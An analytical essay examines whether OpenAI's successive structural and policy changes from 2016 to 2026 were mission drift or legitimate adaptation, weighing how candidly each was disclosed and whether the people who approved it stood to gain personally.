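1. Did OpenAI announce the change, or did outsiders discover it?
2. Did the announcement come before the change took effect?
3. Did the people with power to object hear of it, such as directors, attorneys general, major donors and staff?
4. Did OpenAI give the reasons its leaders really acted on?
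5. Did it keep to those reasons later?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether the stated reasons were the real ones, because they would need to see private papers. OpenAI is unusual because Musk's lawsuits made public hundreds of emails, messages and journal entries. Both sides chose which passages to publicise, so the context of each quotation matters.

### Announced drift and quiet adaptation

An organisation can drift from its mission even if it announces every change. A shelter for homeless people with ten rooms might, for example, let one more room to tourists each year to pay for repairs. It announces each change months ahead and gives the true reason, and nobody objects because one room seems a small loss. After ten years it is a hotel, though it still calls itself a shelter. The answer to all five questions was yes every time. The announcements gave donors ten chances to stop the drift,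 but they didn't make the changes consistent with the shelter's purpose. Similarly, OpenAI announced that its directors could weigh shareholders' returns against the mission, but the rule still departs from the Charter.

Legitimate adaptation can also go undisclosed at first. A laboratory should fix a security flaw before describing it, and announcing talks with an investor would weaken its negotiating position. Commercial and security reasons can justify withholding such information from the public for a while, because rivals and hackers could exploit it. They hardly ever justify withholding it from the board, since directors can keep a confidence and need the facts to do their job.

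Hiding a change from people who could stop it is much stronger evidence of mission drift than telling them is of legitimate adaptation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mission-led laboratory would tell its board about a major change 95% of the time and a profit-led one 70% of the time, since even profit-led managers usually obey the rules. An observer who starts at even odds should put the chance that the laboratory is mission-led at 58% if it told the board, and at only 14% if it didn't. Disclosure suggests that the leaders expected their reasons to survive scrutiny, but it can't show that the reasons were good.

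### What "open" meant in 2016

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research freely might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied. He considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a short time. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use OpenAI's published work to build the unsafe kind. He added that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

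OpenAI (2024) published this email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its reply to an earlier lawsuit by Musk, and it is good evidence against any claim that Musk thought the openness was permanent. But in the main text OpenAI ended the quotation with an ellipsis, omitting a parenthetical remark in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI also released the whole email, so it didn't suppress the remark, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quoted it. Still, readers of the shortened quotation see only a safety reason for closing later. They miss that recruitment was a reason for being open at the start, which applicants were unlikely to be told.

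The launch announcement was aimed mainly at applicants. A few days before the launch, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Someone who joined because OpenAI shared its work might have wanted to know that its leaders already expected to share less.

The founders weren't very secretive about the safety reason, though. In June 2015 Altman proposed an ongoing conversation about what to open-source, and that November he suggested a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. When a Wired fact-checker asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was best in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording. But in its 2016 tax return, OpenAI said without qualification that it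 wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly.

OpenAI announced its retreat from openness in its 2018 Charter, before most of the retreat happened. Its safety reason dated from at least January 2016, but it is less clear that safety remained the only reason. Two months before the Charter, Musk forwarded Brockman and Sutskever an email from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla. Karpathy argued that OpenAI had too little money to compete with Google and was helping Google "for free" by publishing. The email doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders acted on this argument. But the Charter mentioned only safety and security, and when OpenAI withheld technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it also gave competition as a reason. That was candid, but if competition already mattered in 2018, OpenAI should have disclosed it five years earlier.

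### The talks of 2017

In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, according to a timeline by OpenAI. That was far more than donors were giving. The next day Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. The need for capital was therefore a real reason for change, and OpenAI has given it ever since. Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it even before OpenAI launched, so he can't easily present himself as a defender of the pure nonprofit.

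The founders fell out over who would control the new company. Musk wanted most of the equity, initial control and the post of chief executive. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They worried that Musk could end up with absolute control over AGI, and admitted that the prospect of financial return had kept them from saying so. "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation," they wrote. They also told Altman that they couldn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive, because his stated reasons had changed.

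At the trial in May 2026, Altman still cited Musk's wish for control as a reason for the breakdown. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he recalled that when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said he might pass it to his children. The 2017 email shows that OpenAI didn't invent this worry for the trial.

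Musk answered "Honest Thoughts" within ten minutes. He wrote that they could start their own company or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would give no more money until they firmly committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". The day after that, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it.

### Brockman's journal

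About six weeks later, on 6 November, Brockman wrote in his private journal that he and Sutskever had concluded over breakfast that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. He added that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited this note along with Zilis's September message when she sent the case to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff interpreted the ruling as showing substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances".

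OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responds with longer extracts and says Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" by giving him two more board seats, promising not to leave for some time, and agreeing not to recruit their colleagues if they left. They never accepted. On this account, the note would show Brockman refusing to make a promise he might break. The next lines support this reading, because in them he drafted a truthful reply instead, saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. Accepting might also have brought back Musk's donations, so Brockman had a financial reason to fake commitment. Yuan (2026) reports in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Brockman testified in court that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

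Another sentence in the same entry is harder for OpenAI to explain. Brockman expected Musk to complain, correctly, that the others "weren't honest with him in the end", since they had still hoped for a for-profit, "just without him". OpenAI replies that the preference for a for-profit was no secret from Musk or his staff. That may be true, but it doesn't address their hope of having one without him. Elsewhere in the entry Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and OpenAI concedes that its leaders privately considered removing Musk from the board. Brockman may only have been imagining how a later conversion would look, since he had just predicted that one would cause "a very nasty fight", but even so, he thought Musk's complaint would be correct.

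Musk's lawyers also quoted Brockman's remark that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. The remark helps Brockman's case as much as it hurts it, because OpenAI kept Musk on the board. Musk left voluntarily three months later, after Brockman and Sutskever had tried to raise money for the nonprofit.

Other entries concern money. In August or September 2017 (press accounts differ), Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, also quotes him as writing in November, "It would be nice to be making the billions." Brockman told the jury he had meant that a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters, a Californian news site. These entries don't make the need for computers, the reason OpenAI gave the public, any less real,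 but they show that it wasn't the only reason Brockman had in mind.

Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that he couldn't see how OpenAI had defrauded Musk unless someone had explicitly promised him never to create a for-profit subsidiary. That standard is sensible for fraud but too demanding for candour, because people can mislead a partner without promising anything. The trial didn't settle the matter, because Musk's fraud claims never reached the jury, which found that he had brought his other claims too late.

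On the evidence so far, Brockman and Sutskever were open with Musk about wanting a for-profit but less open about wanting one without him. In November 2017 Musk was still a director and, by his own account in Brockman's notes, the source of 70% of the cash. They were therefore holding back from someone with the power to object, though for a few months at most. Holding back brought them little money because Musk had already stopped his direct donations.

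### Who heard about the subsidiary, and when

Early disclosure worked as it should with OpenAI's first replacement for the 2017 plan, an initial coin offering (the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public). In January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it and that he would ask the whole staff for their views, because it was important to "give people the chance to weigh in early". Within ten days Musk refused to support the idea, and Brockman replied that OpenAI's thinking had moved in the same direction.

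In the same reply, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground. He had "truly" wanted a for-profit in November, so he was probably less devoted to the non-profit than this sounds. But he also wrote that investors had a very large appetite and that Altman was working on another way to raise funds.

Musk then received a series of messages about what became the 2019 subsidiary:

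- 25 March 2018: Zilis wrote that Altman was thinking of letting four or five large companies invest, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in.
- 23 April 2018: She added that it would be equity with a fixed maximum return, sold through an unusual subsidiary, and that Altman wanted to start within four to six weeks.
- Later in 2018: Altman sent Musk a term sheet of about four pages. Musk admitted in court that he "didn't read the whole document", according to The Verge Today's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?* (2026).
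- 6 March 2019: Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement and asked for changes. On the day it came out, Musk asked OpenAI only to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.

Musk knew the outline of the plan a year before the public did, so his complaint about concealment is much weaker for the subsidiary than for November 2017.

The public had less warning than the nonprofit's directors, who could have objected earlier. OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, about two weeks after Zilis's first message. In it, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" but didn't mention that Altman was already designing an investment with returns of up to 50 times. A researcher deciding whether to join that spring would have learned of OpenAI's duty to humanity, but not that it was about to seek investors. When OpenAI (2019) announced the subsidiary in *OpenAI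 LP* on 11 March 2019, it had already raised its first round, and the cap on returns had risen to 100 times.

### What OpenAI cut from the 2019 announcement

The draft that Altman sent Musk survives in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, so outsiders can compare what OpenAI nearly told the public with what it did:

| Subject | Draft of 6 March 2019 | Published text of 11 March 2019 |
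|---|---|---|
| Why a pure nonprofit wasn't enough | OpenAI had been unable to raise the billions it needed | OpenAI wanted to raise more capital while serving its mission |
| Why it didn't become an ordinary company | It was "afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission" | No existing legal structure "strikes the right balance" |
| Income before AGI | Open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing" | Hoped to work out how to create a return only after building safe AGI |
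| Later changes to the structure | Not mentioned | "We may update our implementation as the world changes" |

The added line about later changes made the announcement more honest, and OpenAI can fairly cite it when critics say nobody warned them about the changes in 2025. In the next sentence, OpenAI promised to remain committed to the mission "regardless of how the world evolves". It allowed for changes to its structure but not to its mission, a distinction its leaders still draw.

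Cutting the passage about licensing made the announcement less honest. Altman told Musk in his covering email that OpenAI was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. That July, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its technology before AGI. It was reasonable to keep the negotiations quiet, but the bracketed passage in the draft would have prepared readers for the licensing without revealing anything about the talks. Perhaps somebody cut it only to save space, but its absence still left the impression that commercial products were far off when they were months away.

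OpenAI also replaced a plain admission that it had failed to raise enough money. The failure was embarrassing because OpenAI had announced $1 billion in commitments when it launched in 2015. Musk had proposed that figure so as not to sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever nobody else gave. By OpenAI's later count, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others, together about a seventh of the announced amount. Admitting the shortfall would have strengthened OpenAI's case for taking investors. The reason it published instead was true but less complete than the one it had written down five days before.

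The published text also included the expectation that later investors would get lower profit caps. OpenAI instead agreed to let the cap rise each year. It apparently did not announce the change, which the public learned of from The Economist.

### What the board knew in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. This was more serious than a complaint about management style, because a nonprofit board can object only to what it hears about, and it hears most things from the chief executive. The directors announced their decision promptly but barely explained it, and fell short of the standard of candour they had applied to Altman. They gave no examples, so staff and investors could not judge the charge, and Altman was reinstated within five days.

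Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the directors responsible for the mission had no chance to question in advance the most important commercial step OpenAI had taken, whatever Altman's reason for not telling them.

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Bret Taylor cited these conclusions in reply to Toner, and they are a real defence because the lawyers interviewed many people and read thousands of documents. But OpenAI released no full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers assessed particular statements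 by Altman. The finding that his conduct didn't require his removal also doesn't rule out that he misled people.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that lawyers played in May 2026 that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and "not always" when asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that Murati agreed that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another.

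Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and her testimony gives one side of a private conversation. But she risked prosecution if she lied, and press reports had described what looks like the same incident a year before the trial. Her testimony also doesn't directly contradict the review, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive partly over what he says about safety checks without believing that any product is unsafe.

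One false statement about one release would weaken a defence that OpenAI relies on heavily, that the nonprofit was in control throughout, though it would not show that OpenAI had changed its purpose. Formal control protects the mission only to the extent that the people who hold it are well informed. The safety board and the nonprofit's directors could both have kept a commercial secret, so the usual excuses for not disclosing something don't justify withholding it from them.

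### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

Former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders whether a company's stated reasons were its real ones. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned.

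Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. As chief executive he was responsible for what he signed, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, just as the term sheet doesn't prove that Musk had read it. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

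The agreements also make the scarcity of complaints from former staff before May 2024 weak evidence in OpenAI's defense. Suppose that something was wrong, that ten people who knew of it had left, and that each independently had a 20% chance of speaking out (all invented figures). The chance that at least one would speak would be 89%, so silence would be reassuring. If a threat to their savings cut each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one would speak would fall to 18%, and silence would offer almost no reassurance. In April 2025, less than a year after OpenAI lifted the restrictions, twelve former employees submitted their brief in Musk's case.

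An ordinary company might use such agreements to protect trade secrets or avoid bad publicity, though a confidentiality clause can protect trade secrets without forbidding opinions or being kept secret itself. OpenAI had said its primary duty was to humanity, so it had less excuse than most companies for buying silence about whether it was fulfilling that duty.

### A restructuring argued in public

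OpenAI handled its 2024–25 restructuring much better than its 2019 one. It published its plan ten months before anything took effect, and people with the power to object did so during that time. OpenAI then dropped the part that would have ended nonprofit control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and the attorneys general.

This reveals less about OpenAI's motives than about the value of disclosure. OpenAI could hardly have moved a charity's main asset without the attorneys general noticing, so a profit-led company would have told them too. OpenAI had also accepted the investors' terms before it asked anyone else. The public could still object, but if OpenAI had abandoned the restructuring, $6.6 billion of the investors' money would have turned into debt.

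OpenAI's reasons only partly held up. It consistently said that it needed capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares. But the December plan also presented ending nonprofit control as part of the solution. The recapitalization then went through with the nonprofit still appointing every director, so ending that control can't have been as necessary as OpenAI had implied. Its leaders have since cited nonprofit control as proof of continuity, though they had proposed giving it up and dropped that proposal under pressure.

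### Changes that nobody announced

OpenAI didn't hide the new wording of its mission, since its tax returns are public, but it didn't draw attention to the change either. The return for 2024 became available in November 2025, after the restructuring was complete. According to Gioino, Ebrahim was the first to notice that "safely" had been removed. Anyone who wanted to object was too late, because the attorneys general had already approved the organisation that the new wording described.

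Gioino quotes an explanation from OpenAI's announcement of the restructuring, that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world", which is wording from the 2019 announcement. So the explanation seems to concern the move from the founders' wording to the Charter's in 2018 and 2019. It doesn't explain OpenAI's later edits to its tax returns. The most likely explanation for the last edit is that someone replaced an old text with the sentence OpenAI used everywhere else. A short note saying so would have been easy to add.

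### The pledge of April 2026

In "Our principles", Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. As Desmarais notes, he also acknowledged that OpenAI was "a much larger force in the world" than a few years earlier. The pledge is useful because it covers most of the five questions and outsiders can check it against later events.

OpenAI's promise to explain its revisions started badly. Altman published it in a set of principles that left out the Charter's stop-and-assist clause and primary duty to humanity, and he didn't explain either omission. The principles cover much of the same ground as the Charter, and journalists read them as a replacement. Having made that promise, OpenAI should expect that reading and either confirm or correct it, even though Altman could argue that nothing needed explaining because the Charter remained in place.

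Over the following months, OpenAI did better at disclosing and explaining decisions about particular models. It announced the restrictions on Astra the day it tightened them, disclosed its two-week training pause in August once the pause was over, and gave reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra before the planned launch. It also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework while the old version was still in force. These were changes of practice more than of principle, and OpenAI was under close scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face, but it explained them sooner and more fully than most earlier changes.

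OpenAI has not fulfilled the pledge on the most important points. Seven months after the new principles appeared, it still hadn't said whether they or the Charter take precedence, or whether it would still stop competing with a safer project that was ahead. It has no commercial or security reason to withhold these answers, because rivals couldn't use them against it. Answering would also let staff, directors and the attorneys general know which promise they can hold the company to.

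## Whether the people who decided gained personally

A leader can explain a change fully and still misjudge it, especially when they stand to profit. Personal gain doesn't prove mission drift, since a founder can get rich from a change the mission needed. But it is another possible reason for the decision, so if the people who say the mission required a change also profited from it, an observer should want more evidence than their word.

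An example with invented figures shows how much a personal stake can weaken a board's approval as evidence. Suppose that when the mission needs a change, any competent board would approve it 90% of the time. When the mission doesn't need it, directors with nothing to gain would approve it 10% of the time, and directors who would profit from it 60% of the time. For an observer who starts at even odds, the disinterested board's approval raises the probability that the mission needed the change to 90%, while the interested board's approval raises it only slightly, to 60%. To get from 60% to 90%, the observer would need other evidence that is six times as likely if the change was necessary as if it wasn't, perhaps letters from several investors who refused to invest without it.

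### How the law treats insiders who gain

US federal tax law similarly forbids private inurement, the passing of a charity's income or assets to insiders such as founders and directors. The ban doesn't cover reasonable pay for real work. A charity that breaks it can lose its tax exemption, which punishes the charity more than the insider, so in 1996 Congress added a penalty for the insider. It applies to an excess benefit transaction, in which an insider receives more value than he gives in return. He must repay the excess and pay a 25% tax on it, plus another 200% if he doesn't repay in time.

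Under the tax regulations, a charity's pay is presumed reasonable only if directors without a conflict of interest approved it in advance, compared it with pay at similar organisations, and recorded their reasons at the time. If they did, the tax authority has to prove that the pay was too high.

Delaware's courts normally leave business decisions to directors. But in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the state's Supreme Court held that people who stand on both sides of a deal must prove that it was entirely fair, in both process and price. They can be relieved of that burden if well-informed directors with no interest in the deal approve it.

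The rules on pay generally judge an agreement by what the parties knew when they made it. A stake that looked almost worthless in 2018 may have been reasonable pay then, even if it is worth billions now. No court has found that anyone at OpenAI broke these rules. The rules cover whether an insider received too much, but not whether someone who already owned such a stake could judge later changes impartially.

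### Equity in OpenAI

Altman owns no shares in OpenAI directly, but he has a small indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity and did the job because he loved it. Reuters reported in 2024 that he had also cited the board's need for a majority of directors without a stake. At the trial, according to Bloomberg Government, he testified that he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and had later given early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that".

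In September 2024, while the board was considering the restructuring, news reports said Altman would receive his first equity stake in the company. Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024), in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*, described a plan to give him 7%, worth about $10.5 billion at the time. Altman told staff there was no plan for a "giant equity stake" (NBC Boston, *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*). Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had discussed equity for Altman but no specific figures. When OpenAI completed the recapitalization a year later, Altman received no stake (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman to Receive No Stake in OpenAI’s New Structure*, 2025).

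Altman now regrets having no shares. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) summarises an interview in which he called his exposure a "tiny, tiny sliver" and said that going without equity had made people trust him less, because most of them don't think that way.

Other founders did much better. Brockman testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, about 3.5% of the company at its latest valuation. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports that he had invested no money of his own. A week later Sutskever put his stake at roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation* adds that court filings don't show the stake's legal form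 or when he earned it.

These fortunes can't by themselves distinguish drift from adaptation, because either would have made the founders rich if the company succeeded. How a particular change affected them matters more. Insiders with equity had a direct personal interest in one of the most disputed changes, the removal in 2025 of the 2019 limit on returns. The limit covered employees as well as investors, so removing it raised the most that these insiders could ever receive.

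### Stakes in companies that trade with OpenAI

Altman's larger financial interests are in companies that have done business with OpenAI. Musk's lawyers showed the jury a list of Altman's holdings in nine such companies, with a total value of more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The list included $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

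The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of the conflict of interest. OpenAI agreed to a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of the $4 billion Forbes estimates he owns. Bloomberg Law's *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year’s Largest IPO* (2026) reports that Cerebras's shares rose about 68% on their first day of trading. Even so, Altman's gain would have been small.

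Altman's stake in Helion is a much more serious conflict. It makes up about two-fifths of his estimated wealth and, at the $5.4 billion private valuation Reuters gives, amounts to almost a third of the company. Helion has no revenue, so a customer like OpenAI could do a lot to convince investors that it has a future. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to look into working with Helion, and that he vouched for the deal. He said he recused himself "on both sides" from the 2024 agreement and didn't sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026, when the two companies were exploring a larger deal.

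Altman recused himself from the final decision, but by then he had already suggested Helion as a partner and recommended it. Directors who depend on their chief executive for information may find it hard to disregard his advice. But OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and a chief executive who knows energy companies well might have proposed Helion even if he owned none of it.

The partnership with Reddit in May 2024 raises a similar problem. Altman's shares were worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public earlier that year, so each 1% rise in the price would have added about $6 million. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman answered that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms. He called this a standard recusal, but recusal normally means staying out of a matter,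 and he took part in the talks.

Brockman has outside interests too. Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) reports that he owns part of Helion and held shares in Cerebras at various times when OpenAI discussed buying it. In 2017 Altman gave him a stake, then worth $10 million, in the family office that manages Altman's private fortune. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, warned Musk that Brockman might feel "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. When lawyers asked Brockman about his loyalty to Altman, he said he wouldn't put it quite like that. The founders were arguing that year over who should run a for-profit OpenAI, so the gift is some reason to discount Brockman's support for Altman in that argument.

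After Altman's return in 2023, a new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts among directors and officers. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May that OpenAI had disclosed none of the details. That month, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the securities regulator to scrutinise OpenAI's listing documents for the same reason. If OpenAI published who decided each deal and what comparison with other suppliers they relied on, it would answer much of this criticism without revealing prices.

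### Pay and share sales

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reports that this average was about six times Google's when Google went public, after adjusting for inflation, and that the total equalled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue. Altman's salary in 2024 was $76,001.

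Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so OpenAI has arranged sales for its staff. In late 2024 SoftBank, a Japanese investor, agreed to buy $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Each former employee was assured of being able to sell at least $2 million of stock, and up to $10 million if there was enough demand, according to Fortune (2024).

The next sale was four times as large. According to Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025), OpenAI authorised the sale of $10.3 billion in shares, and current and former employees sold about two-thirds of that. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 people took part and that about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the proceeds, and the others averaged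 roughly $8 million each.

News of the completed sale came on 2 October 2025, less than four weeks before the recapitalization. The buyers presumably paid partly for the conventional shares they expected to own soon. If so, hundreds of people at OpenAI had profited from the restructuring before the attorneys general finished reviewing it. Most of them had no vote on the restructuring but could still influence it.

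Loeber's *A timeline of the OpenAI board* lists the four directors who remained after Altman's dismissal in November 2023 as Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever. Of these, only Sutskever worked at OpenAI and had a stake in it. The dismissal put in doubt a share sale that staff were expecting at a valuation of about $86 billion, and most of them threatened to leave. Many may have trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse, so the threat doesn't prove that they acted for money. Sutskever voted against his own financial interest when he supported the dismissal, because it endangered his fortune. He then signed the staff letter demanding that the board resign.

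### Power and standing

Tax law doesn't count power or fame as private inurement, but they may matter more than another billion dollars to people who are already rich. When Vanity Fair's interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, Altman said this "would be closer to true". According to Dina, he described the job as the most interesting and most impactful in the world, and said he wanted to leave a mark.

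A leader who wanted power would lead OpenAI differently from one who wanted money. A leader who wanted money might rush out products or raise prices. One who wanted to be the person who built AGI might accept losses for years, but would resist stopping to help a rival or letting a board dismiss him. OpenAI's silence about its stop-and-assist clause fits a desire for power at least as well as it fits greed. It also fits a sincere belief that OpenAI would handle AGI better than its rivals.

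Directors also gain standing. A seat on the board of one of the world's most valuable companies brings influence and invitations even to someone who owns no shares, and a director who is often difficult may lose that seat.

### Who approved each change

The most useful question about any change is whether the people who approved it would have gained from it. These are the known interests in four decisions:

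| Decision | Who approved it | Known interests |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit subsidiary, 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Brockman, a director, had received a stake in 2018 |
| Reddit partnership, May 2024 | The board, which had the final say on terms | Altman owned Reddit shares and took part in the talks |
| Helion agreement, 2024 | OpenAI, with Altman recused | Altman owned a large stake and had recommended Helion |
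| Recapitalization, October 2025 | The nonprofit's board, after two attorneys general had reviewed it | No director held direct equity; some had outside businesses in AI or data centres |

OpenAI said in 2019 that only a minority of its directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and that only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rule was sensible, but it didn't cover a director's shares in other companies, such as Reddit or Helion.

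The same gap affects OpenAI's definition of an independent director. Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, points out that OpenAI defined independence narrowly, as having no equity in its for-profit. The Information lists Taylor as a co-founder of Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, and D'Angelo as chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service offers chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals. It lists Adebayo Ogunlesi as head of Global Infrastructure Partners, which invests in data centres, and as a senior executive at its owner, BlackRock. Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) presents such conflicts as part of a longer pattern.

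These positions alone don't show how much any director would gain from a particular decision. The conflicts may not favour OpenAI's growth. Loeber considers Poe a significant conflict for D'Angelo, but an executive whose product competes with ChatGPT might profit if OpenAI slowed down. A data centre investor has a clearer interest in OpenAI's expansion, though this depends on whether his firm gets the business.

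The recapitalization is OpenAI's strongest example of a decision made without personal gain. The people with the formal vote held no direct equity, and Brockman had not been a director since 2023. However, the board did not have a free choice of structure. Chan Loui notes that OpenAI might have had to return $20 billion of the $40 billion it raised in April 2025 if it hadn't restructured by the end of that year. This condition supports OpenAI's case by providing independent evidence that large sums depended on the change. But it also meant that OpenAI had made refusal very expensive before its disinterested directors voted on the final structure.

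### What a stock market listing would change

A stock exchange listing would let insiders sell far more shares, and much faster, usually after a waiting period of about six months. If OpenAI instead kept the $30 million limit from its 2025 sale, Brockman would need about a thousand such sales to sell his whole stake. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth about $44 billion, before allowing for any new shares.

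Staff would also see each day what a cautious decision cost them. If OpenAI cancelled a model and the share price fell by 10%, Brockman would lose about $3 billion on paper. Altman has said that if the price falls because OpenAI missed its profit targets, "then it falls", and that the mission comes before returns if the two conflict. This is easier for him to say than for most of his colleagues, because he has so little directly at stake. In September he ruled out a listing in 2026 because of the work still to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). This delays a large payday for insiders, though investors' lukewarm response to OpenAI's private fundraising that autumn suggests that waiting may also have made commercial sense.

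Going public would also improve disclosure. American rules require a listed company to report how much of its stock its directors and top executives own and how much they are paid, and to describe most deals above $120,000 in which one of them has a material interest. A large new contract with Helion would probably fall under this rule. Sutskever, who has left and owns less than 1%, wouldn't have to appear in the ownership table. Friar told the Associated Press that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet". They would mostly be doing so for shareholders, but critics who care about the mission could read the same documents.

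### How well the defences hold up

OpenAI had to pay researchers what its competitors would pay them. This is a strong defence of giving equity to ordinary staff, particularly since Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. Tax regulations also let a charity compare its pay with that of for-profit companies. But even if the pay was justified, a researcher hired in 2024 who owns shares gains when the share price rises, so the board still has to judge how far to trust that researcher's opinion on whether to remove a limit on profits.

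The original grant of Brockman's stake in 2018 looks defensible. Brockman argues that he took a risk. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026) reports his testimony that there was no sign at the time that OpenAI would ever succeed financially, and that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission". His share also isn't large for a founder. A pay consultant told Goldman and colleagues that male founders who have raised more than $90 million typically own about 6.5%.

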